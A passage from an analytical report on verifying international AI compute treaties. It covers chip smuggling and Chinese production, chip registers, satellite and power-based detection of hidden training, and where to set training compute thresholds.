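Smuggling may also be less common under a treaty than it is now. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and Beijing has no reason to help enforce an American rule aimed at China. If China joined a treaty, it would have a duty to find the chips. It might do this badly, but its police and tax records would give it access to far more information than American journalists have.

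### Factories outside the monitors' view

China's own chip industry is a bigger gap in the accounting than smuggling, because outsiders can't count chips they didn't supply. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites a forecast from the research firm TrendForce that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026, up 83% in a year. The figure measures the number of chips rather than their computing power, and as cited it does not separate Chinese-made chips from imports.

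Another firm, IDC, counted 572,000 accelerators from Huawei and 678,000 from Nvidia in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's share was 34%, so the whole market was about 2 million chips, some 1.3 million of them from Nvidia's competitors. Yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said of its share in China that "we have now dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. He and IDC may have meant different products or months, but a treaty could not work with numbers this far apart.

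China has a good deal of room to expand its production of logic chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have an advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of logic dies (the individual pieces cut from a wafer) each year. Huawei is also building its own plants, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

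Chinese production is still inefficient. SMIC gets far fewer working dies from a wafer than TSMC does, and JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from wafer to finished package, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC. Inspectors arriving in China would therefore find up to eight months' worth of unfinished chips.

Memory limits Chinese production more. In late November 2026, no Chinese company could make high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory, was reportedly doing trial runs of one type. It is building or planning three more plants that could raise its total output from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000, though not all of that would go to AI. Huawei ships high-bandwidth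 memory of its own design but doesn't say who makes it. An earlier Tom's Hardware article named CXMT as its partner. High-bandwidth memory, the component that would be easiest to monitor elsewhere, therefore has no confirmed source in China.

Huawei is still planning on a large scale. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei has moved up the launch of its next generation of chips to early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

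Even when outsiders watch a chip plant closely, its operator may not know who the real customer is. Epoch AI notes that many of the logic dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025 reportedly came from TSMC, although the United States had put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019.

The United States has tried to use chip plants as checkpoints. Until November 2026, a foundry or an approved packaging firm could release a commercial chip for a Chinese designer after certifying that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November export rule ended this for designers based in mainland China, Macau and several other places, so their chips now need a licence or an official ruling that they are not controlled. The Economic Observer (2026), a Chinese business newspaper, describes market reports that TSMC has suspended affected orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below, which include many chips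 for phones and cars. TSMC had not replied to the newspaper's questions.

Those designers may now move production from factories that could host foreign monitors to Chinese plants, which currently can't.

### What the MIRI draft would do about new chips

The MIRI draft would require SMIC, Huawei and CXMT to admit inspectors or stop making AI chips and their memory. This is the draft's strongest measure against hidden production and its most demanding request of China. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a halt technically feasible because the world has so few suitable plants, but they do not assess whether a government would accept it.

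To counter smuggling, the draft relies on its rule that the technical body must approve every movement of covered chips. A shipment that left one registered site and never reached the next would appear as a gap in the records. At present, suppliers have no duty to count servers after selling them, and may not learn for months that a customer has passed them on.

The draft's stricter rule for chipmaking equipment also helps keep the chip count accurate, because a lithography machine in an unmonitored plant keeps adding chips to a hidden stock, whereas a smuggled chip adds only one.

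A hidden chip factory is not yet much of a threat. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the plants needed for frontier chips are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to stay true for some years. Even after that, a hidden factory would be easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

The optional cap on output would help with counting chips as well as with the balance of power. Suppose that 3% of chips go missing, about the share that Epoch estimates is smuggled to China. If the world's stock triples and that share stays the same, the number of missing chips triples too. A cap would limit how many chips inspectors could miss, though it would not make them more accurate.

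### Counting the chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a simple principle: wherever somebody has enough computing capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

- keeping new chips from reaching uncontrolled sites
- finding hidden chips that already exist
- making sure that nobody misuses the chips under control

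If governments solved the first completely, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

The existing proposals focus mostly on preventing misuse. Of the eight the paper compares, seven include a register of chip locations and six would track chips from production, but only the MIRI draft and Al Ramiah and colleagues' pause button would cap output. Six would search for data centres by satellite, and five would protect whistleblowers. Neither the pause button nor *Keep the Future Human* has a method for finding hidden sites. The MIRI draft includes more of these measures than any other complete agreement in the comparison, though including them is not evidence that they work.

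Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and that its catalogue of large data centres covered about 3 million, or 15% of the total.

The paper counts H100-equivalents, though it calls them chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares each chip's speed with an H100's at 8-bit precision. The MIRI draft uses 16-bit precision, which makes little difference for most current chips. The number of physical chips to find is different. For example, Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 466,000 physical chips, because many are newer models that are at least twice as fast as an H100.

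The 15.7 million "traced" H100-equivalents are, in effect, an estimate of what seven American companies own. Nobody tracked the individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI takes the chip designers' sales and divides them among large customers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and spending figures. It estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. Adding its estimates for the cloud company CoreWeave (850,000) and for xAI (550,000) gives almost exactly 15.7 million.

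Of the other 4.5 million or so, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) likewise puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a thorough search could trace much of this remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

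An ordinary bookkeeping error can be as large as the million H100-equivalents that might be hidden. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that, because of one stale spreadsheet entry, it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category. This had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch published the mistake, which is a reason to trust its methods.

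Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is or who uses it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but owned very little of that hardware. When the owner and user differ, a register could collect reports on the same chips from both the cloud company and its tenant, so that neither could conceal a cluster unless the other also omitted it.

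These figures are also about a year old, because the data in the explorer that Epoch released in September 2026 end in December 2025. The stock has been growing fast. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so an inspector starting today would have to account for a much larger total than 20 million.

On the other hand, the 15% is only what outsiders could locate from permits, company documents and satellite images when they looked for very large sites. Governments could get the addresses of more than three-quarters of the stock within weeks by requiring seven companies to disclose them. They would still have to search for the remaining few million chips, some of which belong to people who would prefer not to disclose them.

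### Finding data centres that nobody declared

A data centre is easiest to recognise by its cooling. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of power and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Yet the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a lot of cooling stands out in satellite images.

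An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket. If there are only 100, they fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, and satellite images show nothing distinctive. Aerial photographs are sharper but show the same exterior, and a government can refuse to allow the flights.

Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could visit every site in the first group, but the second is much larger, and a small computer cluster's steady demand resembles that of a cold store or a telephone exchange, which are far more common. Utilities would also have to share their records.

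The main test of satellite detection used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, but four sites are too few to establish a sharp boundary at 10 megawatts.

The four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The missed sites also drew only 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. On this evidence, the true limit could be around 4 megawatts, or 4,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings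 for data centres, which would determine how many places inspectors had to visit.

All of this assumes the owner isn't hiding anything. A state that wants to conceal a data centre can disguise or suppress most of the signs investigators look for, at some cost. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They call this part of their analysis highly uncertain.

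Combining methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power. A large secret project also needs builders, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers and allow interviews and challenge inspections. Smaller sites are harder to detect this way too, because they involve fewer people and leave fewer documents.

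### Which designs can work with an incomplete count

How much a hidden site matters depends on what the treaty forbids. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes, running at half their peak speed, would take to reach the training ceilings in four of the proposals.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ FLOP: MIRI draft | 10²⁵ FLOP: pause button | 10²⁷ FLOP: *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* |
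|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | over 600 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months |

The MIRI draft needs the most complete count of chips, because a thousand H100s could exceed its compute limit in just over three weeks at a site that satellites would probably miss. Finding such sites would require sales records, informers and inspections.

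However, a developer who secretly went slightly over that ceiling would end up with something like a model the draft lets people keep, since dozens of models had already passed it by mid-2025. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be more worrying, but it would take 1,000 H100s more than six years, or 10,000 H100s nearly eight months. The draft could therefore tolerate some small hidden clusters at first, but fewer each year as algorithms improved despite the draft's restrictions on research.

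A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is much less vulnerable to an inaccurate chip count. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need six years to reach it, and the chips might wear out first. Only a site with close to 100,000 chips could reach it within a year, and a site that large is hard to hide. But treaties with this ceiling can tolerate more uncounted chips partly because they allow much more powerful models to be trained openly. They also require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that the hidden site with 10,000 chips could pass in 23 days without applying for one.

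The conditional treaty does not yet set a compute threshold to test, but its safety institutes would be unwise to choose one so low that sites too small to find could quickly exceed it.

Agreements among supplier countries don't need a full count, because they can put conditions on new chips without knowing where all the old ones are. The United States and China could also exchange lists without a full count, if the lists covered only the largest data centres. Satellites can check those sites best, and a government would take a risk by leaving one out.

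Under any treaty design, it makes sense to control new chips first, because production is currently concentrated and a hidden stock that receives no new chips will shrink as its hardware fails.

Governments could learn much of what they need to know before signing a treaty. Nvidia and the server makers could match serial numbers and delivery records against a physical count at a random sample of data centres in willing countries. That would replace guesses about smuggling with a measured rate of loss in those countries. Researchers could also repeat the satellite test with several hundred known sites between half a megawatt and 20 megawatts, mixed with similar buildings. Some of the sites should belong to a team trying to hide them.

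The remaining uncertainty is China's output. A reliable count would require knowing how many wafers SMIC and Huawei start each month, how many working dies they get from them, and who makes Huawei's memory. Outsiders can make estimates, but inspectors could check them only if the Chinese government let them into the plants.

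## Whether inspectors can tell what the chips are used for

An owner can still use registered chips in a known building to train a forbidden model. The same machines could run a chatbot by day and train its successor at night, and the building would look the same. Inspectors therefore need to learn something about the computation itself, which is what owners most want to keep private. The machines may hold users' conversations, company secrets or military plans, as well as a model's weights.

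Older treaties offer only limited help in checking what chips are used for. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site under challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. Inspectors at a data centre could hardly agree to that, because they need to find out what the computers are doing.

They may also have to notice quite small violations. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s declares that it only runs finished models, but its operator secretly uses one chip in a hundred to train one of them further. The MIRI draft's ceiling for that kind of training is 10²³ FLOP. At half their peak speed, the diverted chips would reach it in just over three weeks:

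100 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²³ ÷ (4.9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 2 million seconds, or 23 days

An inspector who could account for 99% of the site's computing would still miss this diversion. If the ceiling were 10²⁷ FLOP, the diverted computing would take centuries to reach it.

### Inspectors and cameras

The MIRI draft starts with on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, says inspections of data centres could begin immediately.

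Inspectors can count chips, check how they are connected and make sure nobody carries them away, but they can't tell by looking at a rack of machines whether it is training a model or running one. The kind of seal that shows uranium is still in its container would not reveal a change in how chips are used, because a chip can switch tasks in seconds without anyone touching it. Resident inspectors are useful mainly because they can install instruments and stop the owner from tampering with them.

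### Power use

A training step has three parts. The forward pass runs data through the model, the backward pass calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and the update then adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The update depends mostly on the speed of the chip's memory, so power use dips briefly during it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current as the chip handled 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Chips also report their own power use, but the owner's software reads those figures and could replace them with a recording of innocent work.

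The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference. The best disguise used low-rank adaptation, which makes small updates to a few added weights, and mixed these updates with a lot of ordinary inference. The detector caught it between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to check for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

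Inspectors could instead record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200 with a detector that flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing hidden training. When training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within three seconds.

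This method depends on the recording containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm's threshold, the detector completely missed the training run that most resembled permitted work. It raised no extra alarms, so nothing would have warned the inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording. They would also have to repeat it over several days, because a detector set up from a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake. The test used one chip and a very small model, whereas a commercial site runs many large models on thousands of chips.

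A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls. In the simulation, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

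An operator can blur the pulse by varying the amount of work in each step. The best version of this method hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87% of the runs. In a small experiment, the method also needed 93% more computation to produce an equally good model.

However, the hidden run in this simulation used 90% of the site's AI power. The simulation also treated several small training runs, each using about 1%, as normal background. It therefore offers no evidence that a meter would detect the diversion of one chip in a hundred. The operator could also put batteries between the chips and the meter to smooth out the pulse. Inspectors would then need a second meter between the chips and the batteries.

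### Adding up the electricity

Every operation uses energy, so inspectors might hope to find hidden work by comparing the electricity bill with the declared work. The same three researchers tested this idea on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a declared operation could cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the data. A hidden operation at lower precision could cost as little as 0.51. An operator could do the declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive and spend the difference on hidden work:

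hidden work ≈ declared work × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

Declared and hidden work are both fractions of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared number format. The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for things other than computing. If declared work takes up 42% of capacity, hidden work could be as much as 1.16, more than the chip's entire declared capacity. This is possible because an A100 performs the lower-precision operations twice as fast. The 1.16 is a worst case that may not be achievable, but the researchers did hide 0.41.

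The limit fell to 0.059 under the assumptions that inspectors could rerun the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed and could rule out the kinds of hidden work that use the least electricity. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. Even if the lower figure applied to the site with 10,000 H100s, its operator could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 20 days without the electricity use revealing it. Reaching 10²⁷ would take more than 50 years, so this method suits a treaty with a high compute ceiling much better than it suits the MIRI draft.

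### Network traffic

When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange gradients, the corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, each training step produces about 200 gigabytes of gradients, at two bytes each, whereas a thousand-word answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. Heavy traffic between groups of chips would therefore be suspicious, and inspectors could prevent it by giving each group a slow connection.

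Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only enough bandwidth to the outside for text. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. It would also protect confidentiality, because inspectors would check cables and switches without seeing any code or data. The MIRI draft allows such bandwidth limits, as well as limits on the chips' speed and numerical precision.

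A group of 128 H100s can still train a model by itself. At half its peak speed, it would pass the MIRI draft's 10²³ FLOP ceiling in 18 days and reach 10²⁴ in about six months. Slow connections between groups would do more to stop a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which needs many groups working together. Better methods of spreading training across distant sites would weaken this safeguard.

Inspectors could also record the data that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all of this data to show that no undeclared job ran there. The paper doesn't address whether the declared jobs are permitted.

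### Declaring the work and rerunning some of it

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version of this method in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep records of the training that produced them. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check the records.

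Later proposals extend this to inference. The owner logs every job, inspectors rerun a random sample, and then they add up the chip-hours. If honest jobs account for nearly all the time, too little is left for a forbidden training run. Sampling is efficient at catching invented jobs. If 1% of the entries in a log are false, the chance of finding at least one among 300 random entries is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

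A cleverer operator would log only real jobs but exaggerate how long they took. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast each job could have run on that equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this and spotting code written to fool a rerun as unsolved problems. Reruns don't always match the original results exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to allow small discrepancies without leaving room for cheating.

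Rerunning a job requires the model and the user's data, so confidentiality is hardest to protect here. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build a neutral data centre where neither can read the inputs. When a job runs, the owner gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it won't match if the owner later submits different data. The neutral centre checks the match, reruns the job and reports only whether it passed.

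A licensing treaty could use the same codes to confirm that the company released the model that auditors tested. But the neutral centre would hold both governments' secrets and be a target for intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

### Features inside the chips

A chip could record what it runs. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which isolates a job from the machine's owner and can certify which code is running. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually show inspectors most clearly how chips are used.

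Verification features built into chips are hard to trust. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would therefore have to trust that a verification feature in an American chip did nothing else, and the United States would have the same problem with a Huawei chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which the company denied. A treaty that relied on new features in Nvidia's chips would face the same suspicion.

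Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop new chip features that could withstand a capable government that feared being caught. Weaker versions might take months. Owners would then have to replace their chips, which might take four years, or retrofit them, which the MIRI team thinks could take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are.

One retrofit would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

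Export controls may produce simpler checks sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that could be in place within about a year for checking where chips are, who uses them and for what. They think these methods could also help monitor international agreements. But an exporter usually checks on a customer, while treaty inspectors might face a government that controls the building, the staff and the police.

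### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors can interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies, and governments can protect and reward staff who report violations. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple to set up. The methods can also reveal kinds of cheating that no instrument was designed to detect.

Personnel checks are hard to rely on because their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A project that uses most of a data centre would be difficult to keep quiet, but a handful of trusted engineers could divert one chip in a hundred. An authoritarian government could also threaten their families. Harack and colleagues therefore advise against making personnel checks the main support for an agreement.

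### How ready the methods are

According to the three main studies of verification, one from November 2024 and two from 2025, verification is possible in principle, but most of the technology is unfinished. The studies are not fully independent, because Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them and Miles Brundage co-wrote a different pair of the three.

| Study | Possible now | Needs more work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
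| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Chip security features, network taps, power and other sensors | No date in the summary |
| Harack and colleagues | Very little for rules on data-centre computing | Verification devices, a neutral data centre | Devices outside the chip perhaps in months; data-centre rules verifiable after five years of serious effort |
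| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections | Most other methods | Under two years for one retrofit; years for most methods |

None of their summaries gives a price for the whole system. Harack and colleagues say the cost of using even their network-based scheme widely is still unknown.

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, while Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today. The two teams differ mainly in how much access they expect governments to allow. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and note that physical inspections can often replace missing technology, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that governments will guard their secrets closely. Governments willing to let foreign inspectors work inside their data centres could therefore start verification much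 sooner than governments that would let inspectors see only a pass or fail result.

The 2026 experiments make power measurement more promising, particularly for detecting ordinary training. They have not yet shown that it works on a real cluster with thousands of chips, or against an operator who adapts to the detector.

### A worked example

Return to the site with 10,000 H100s that claims to run only finished models, and suppose it secretly uses 3,000 of them for ordinary training. At half their peak speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days. Inspectors would have several chances to notice:

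- Probes on the chips' power cables would record the dips from weight updates, and the building's meter might pick up a regular pulse.
- The network would carry far more data between machines than users' questions and answers require.
- The owner could produce genuine answers for only about 70% of the chip-hours.
- Some of the weights in memory would keep changing, whereas a finished model's weights stay the same.

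The owner might disguise any one of these, but would struggle to keep all the disguises consistent. For example, adding decoy inference to hide the updates would slow the training and give inspectors more time to detect it.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder for inspectors to tell training from inference. In a common form of it, a model generates many attempted answers to a problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the computation. The owner could use 2,900 of the hidden chips to generate attempts and only 100 to update the model.

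The 2,900 chips would never perform the weight update that reveals training, so their power use would resemble that of chips running a busy chatbot. The other 100 would fit inside one of the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The 2,900 chips would send out text and occasionally receive new weights. At one byte per weight, a model with 100 billion weights is 100 gigabytes, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a link of one gigabit per second. A connection too slow for ordinary training might therefore delay reinforcement learning without preventing it.

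The building's meter could also miss reinforcement learning, because Kimpson and colleagues designed their method for training in synchronised steps at a regular pace, and reinforcement learning doesn't have to work that way. They also warn that some innocent inference, such as a large batch of tests, has a similar rhythm to training. Inspectors could therefore miss a violation and accuse an honest company at the same site.

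Rerunning jobs would still help, because after an update the attempts come from a changed model and should stop matching the declared model's outputs. Inspectors might miss the first small changes, since they have to tolerate rounding differences, but they should notice larger ones. They could also look at the questions, because thousands of attempts at the same mathematics problem don't look like ordinary customer traffic, though a company testing its own product might produce something similar.

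Looking at the questions means examining what users write. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using automated classifiers to do this for all inference on monitored chips, covering prompts, answers and the use of software tools. The classifiers are meant to find banned research, but they could also be used to look for reinforcement learning. Many users and governments would object to this more than to a power meter.

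The owner could avoid even these checks by splitting the process between two sites. The declared site would run an unchanged model for what looked like an ordinary customer, who would save the model's attempts and train on them at a small undeclared site. Every rerun would match because the inference was genuine, so inspectors would have to recognise the customer's purpose or find the other site. A treaty would also have to decide whether generating the attempts counts towards the limit on training. If it didn't, a developer could do most of the work openly.

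### Switching chips off

When inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying that its use is permitted, because an unplugged chip draws no power. The rule also gives owners a strong reason to cooperate and to pay for better monitoring.

But the rule could apply to a great many chips at first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that until remote monitoring is secure, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off. Training enough inspectors to cover every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days would be difficult. Unless the technical body accepts some risk of secret training, it might have to shut down many harmless services.

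The draft doesn't say how sure the inspectors must be. A government could exploit this by claiming it was never satisfied with a rival's data centres. The parties could reduce the damage by agreeing in advance on a minimum set of checks for each type of site. For example, they could let a site with slow connections, sealed equipment and regular reruns keep operating while inspectors looked into a minor discrepancy.

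### Lighter checks at military sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, and they are the least likely to welcome foreign inspectors. The MIRI draft would let the technical body use more automated checks at sensitive sites and give inspectors less physical access. The draft says this would make the agreement easier to accept, but concedes that different rules for different sites may seem unfair.

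There is also a security objection to lighter checks at military sites. A government planning to cheat would naturally do so where inspectors see least, and military secrecy would make whistleblowers rarer. If each side suspected the other of cheating this way, lighter checks could undermine confidence in the whole agreement. But without lighter checks, both militaries might stop their governments from signing.

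Some methods reveal little enough to suit these sites. Inspectors can limit the connections between chips without reading any code, and can measure power from outside the room. The 1987 missile treaty worked similarly at former missile plants, where inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles but could not enter the plants. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips away from other sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors don't see it by accident. They also want researchers to study data centres in shipping containers, which the military could move to secret locations while monitoring continued. They are much less optimistic about checking the AI inside weapons, where they expect only limited verification even after five years of work.

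The parties could also cap the number of chips that receive lighter checks. The cap would have to be far lower under the MIRI draft than under a treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a much smaller cluster could break the draft's limit.

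## Where to set compute thresholds and how to amend them

Proposed limits on AI training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. A low limit is harder to enforce, but a high one lets developers openly build more powerful models.

| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on cluster speed above (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
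| 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | – | – |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ (post-training: 10²³) | 10²² | – | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100-equivalents) |
| Pause button | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

The figures for the last three plans come from Koopmanschap and Barten. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge's treaty would let only its joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would cap the laboratory's own models at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

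### How the limits compare with today's models

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. MIRI's ceiling is therefore at most about a hundredth of the compute used in those runs, and the pause button's ceiling is at most about a tenth.

A ceiling of 10²⁷ leaves room for only a short period of growth. The review finds that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the frontier stood at 10²⁶ at the start of 2026, it would reach 10²⁷ around the middle of 2027. The date is approximate because many companies don't publish enough data for outsiders to estimate their training compute with confidence.

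Laws have mostly set higher thresholds than the treaty proposals. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. The treaty drafters chose lower thresholds, even though a needless ban does much more harm than a needless report, because they worry more about what these models could do and expect the same amount of computation to produce a more capable model each year.

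### Why the MIRI team chose its numbers

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues at MIRI started from models that had seemed safe. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and their draft sets its ceiling slightly below that. They expect models at the ceiling to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and wanted a margin for better algorithms. Monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP because models of that size have seemed harmless so far. They call all these numbers guesses that need further study.

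The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. It capped the size of warships and required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large ships. The MIRI draft would require less in this respect, since owners could keep using models that exceed its ceiling.

The drafters chose the limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters to fit these training limits. They assume that the chips work at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed to 1,979 trillion operations a second, and at half of that peak:

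16 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

At 16-bit precision, both times would double. So the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could secretly pass the reporting threshold within two weeks, but would need years to reach the ceiling. The drafters accept this because they think small training runs pose little risk.

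The drafters explain the cluster limit without doing the same calculation for post-training, where the ceiling is only 10²³ FLOP. The same 16 chips would reach that in 73 days at 8-bit precision, so somebody improving an openly released model could break the post-training limit without owning enough chips to have to declare them. The drafters mention that the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double the time to about five months.

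### How quickly a fixed limit becomes outdated

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is:

t = log 100 ÷ log r

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell a hundredfold, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²², the level below which nobody monitors training under the MIRI draft. A developer could also match today's frontier models, which take about 10²⁶ FLOP, by using about 10²⁴, without exceeding the draft's ceiling.

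The table shows how long this would take at different rates. It also shows how much computation today would match a run at MIRI's ceiling three years from now, when the first review conference would take place if the draft took effect today.

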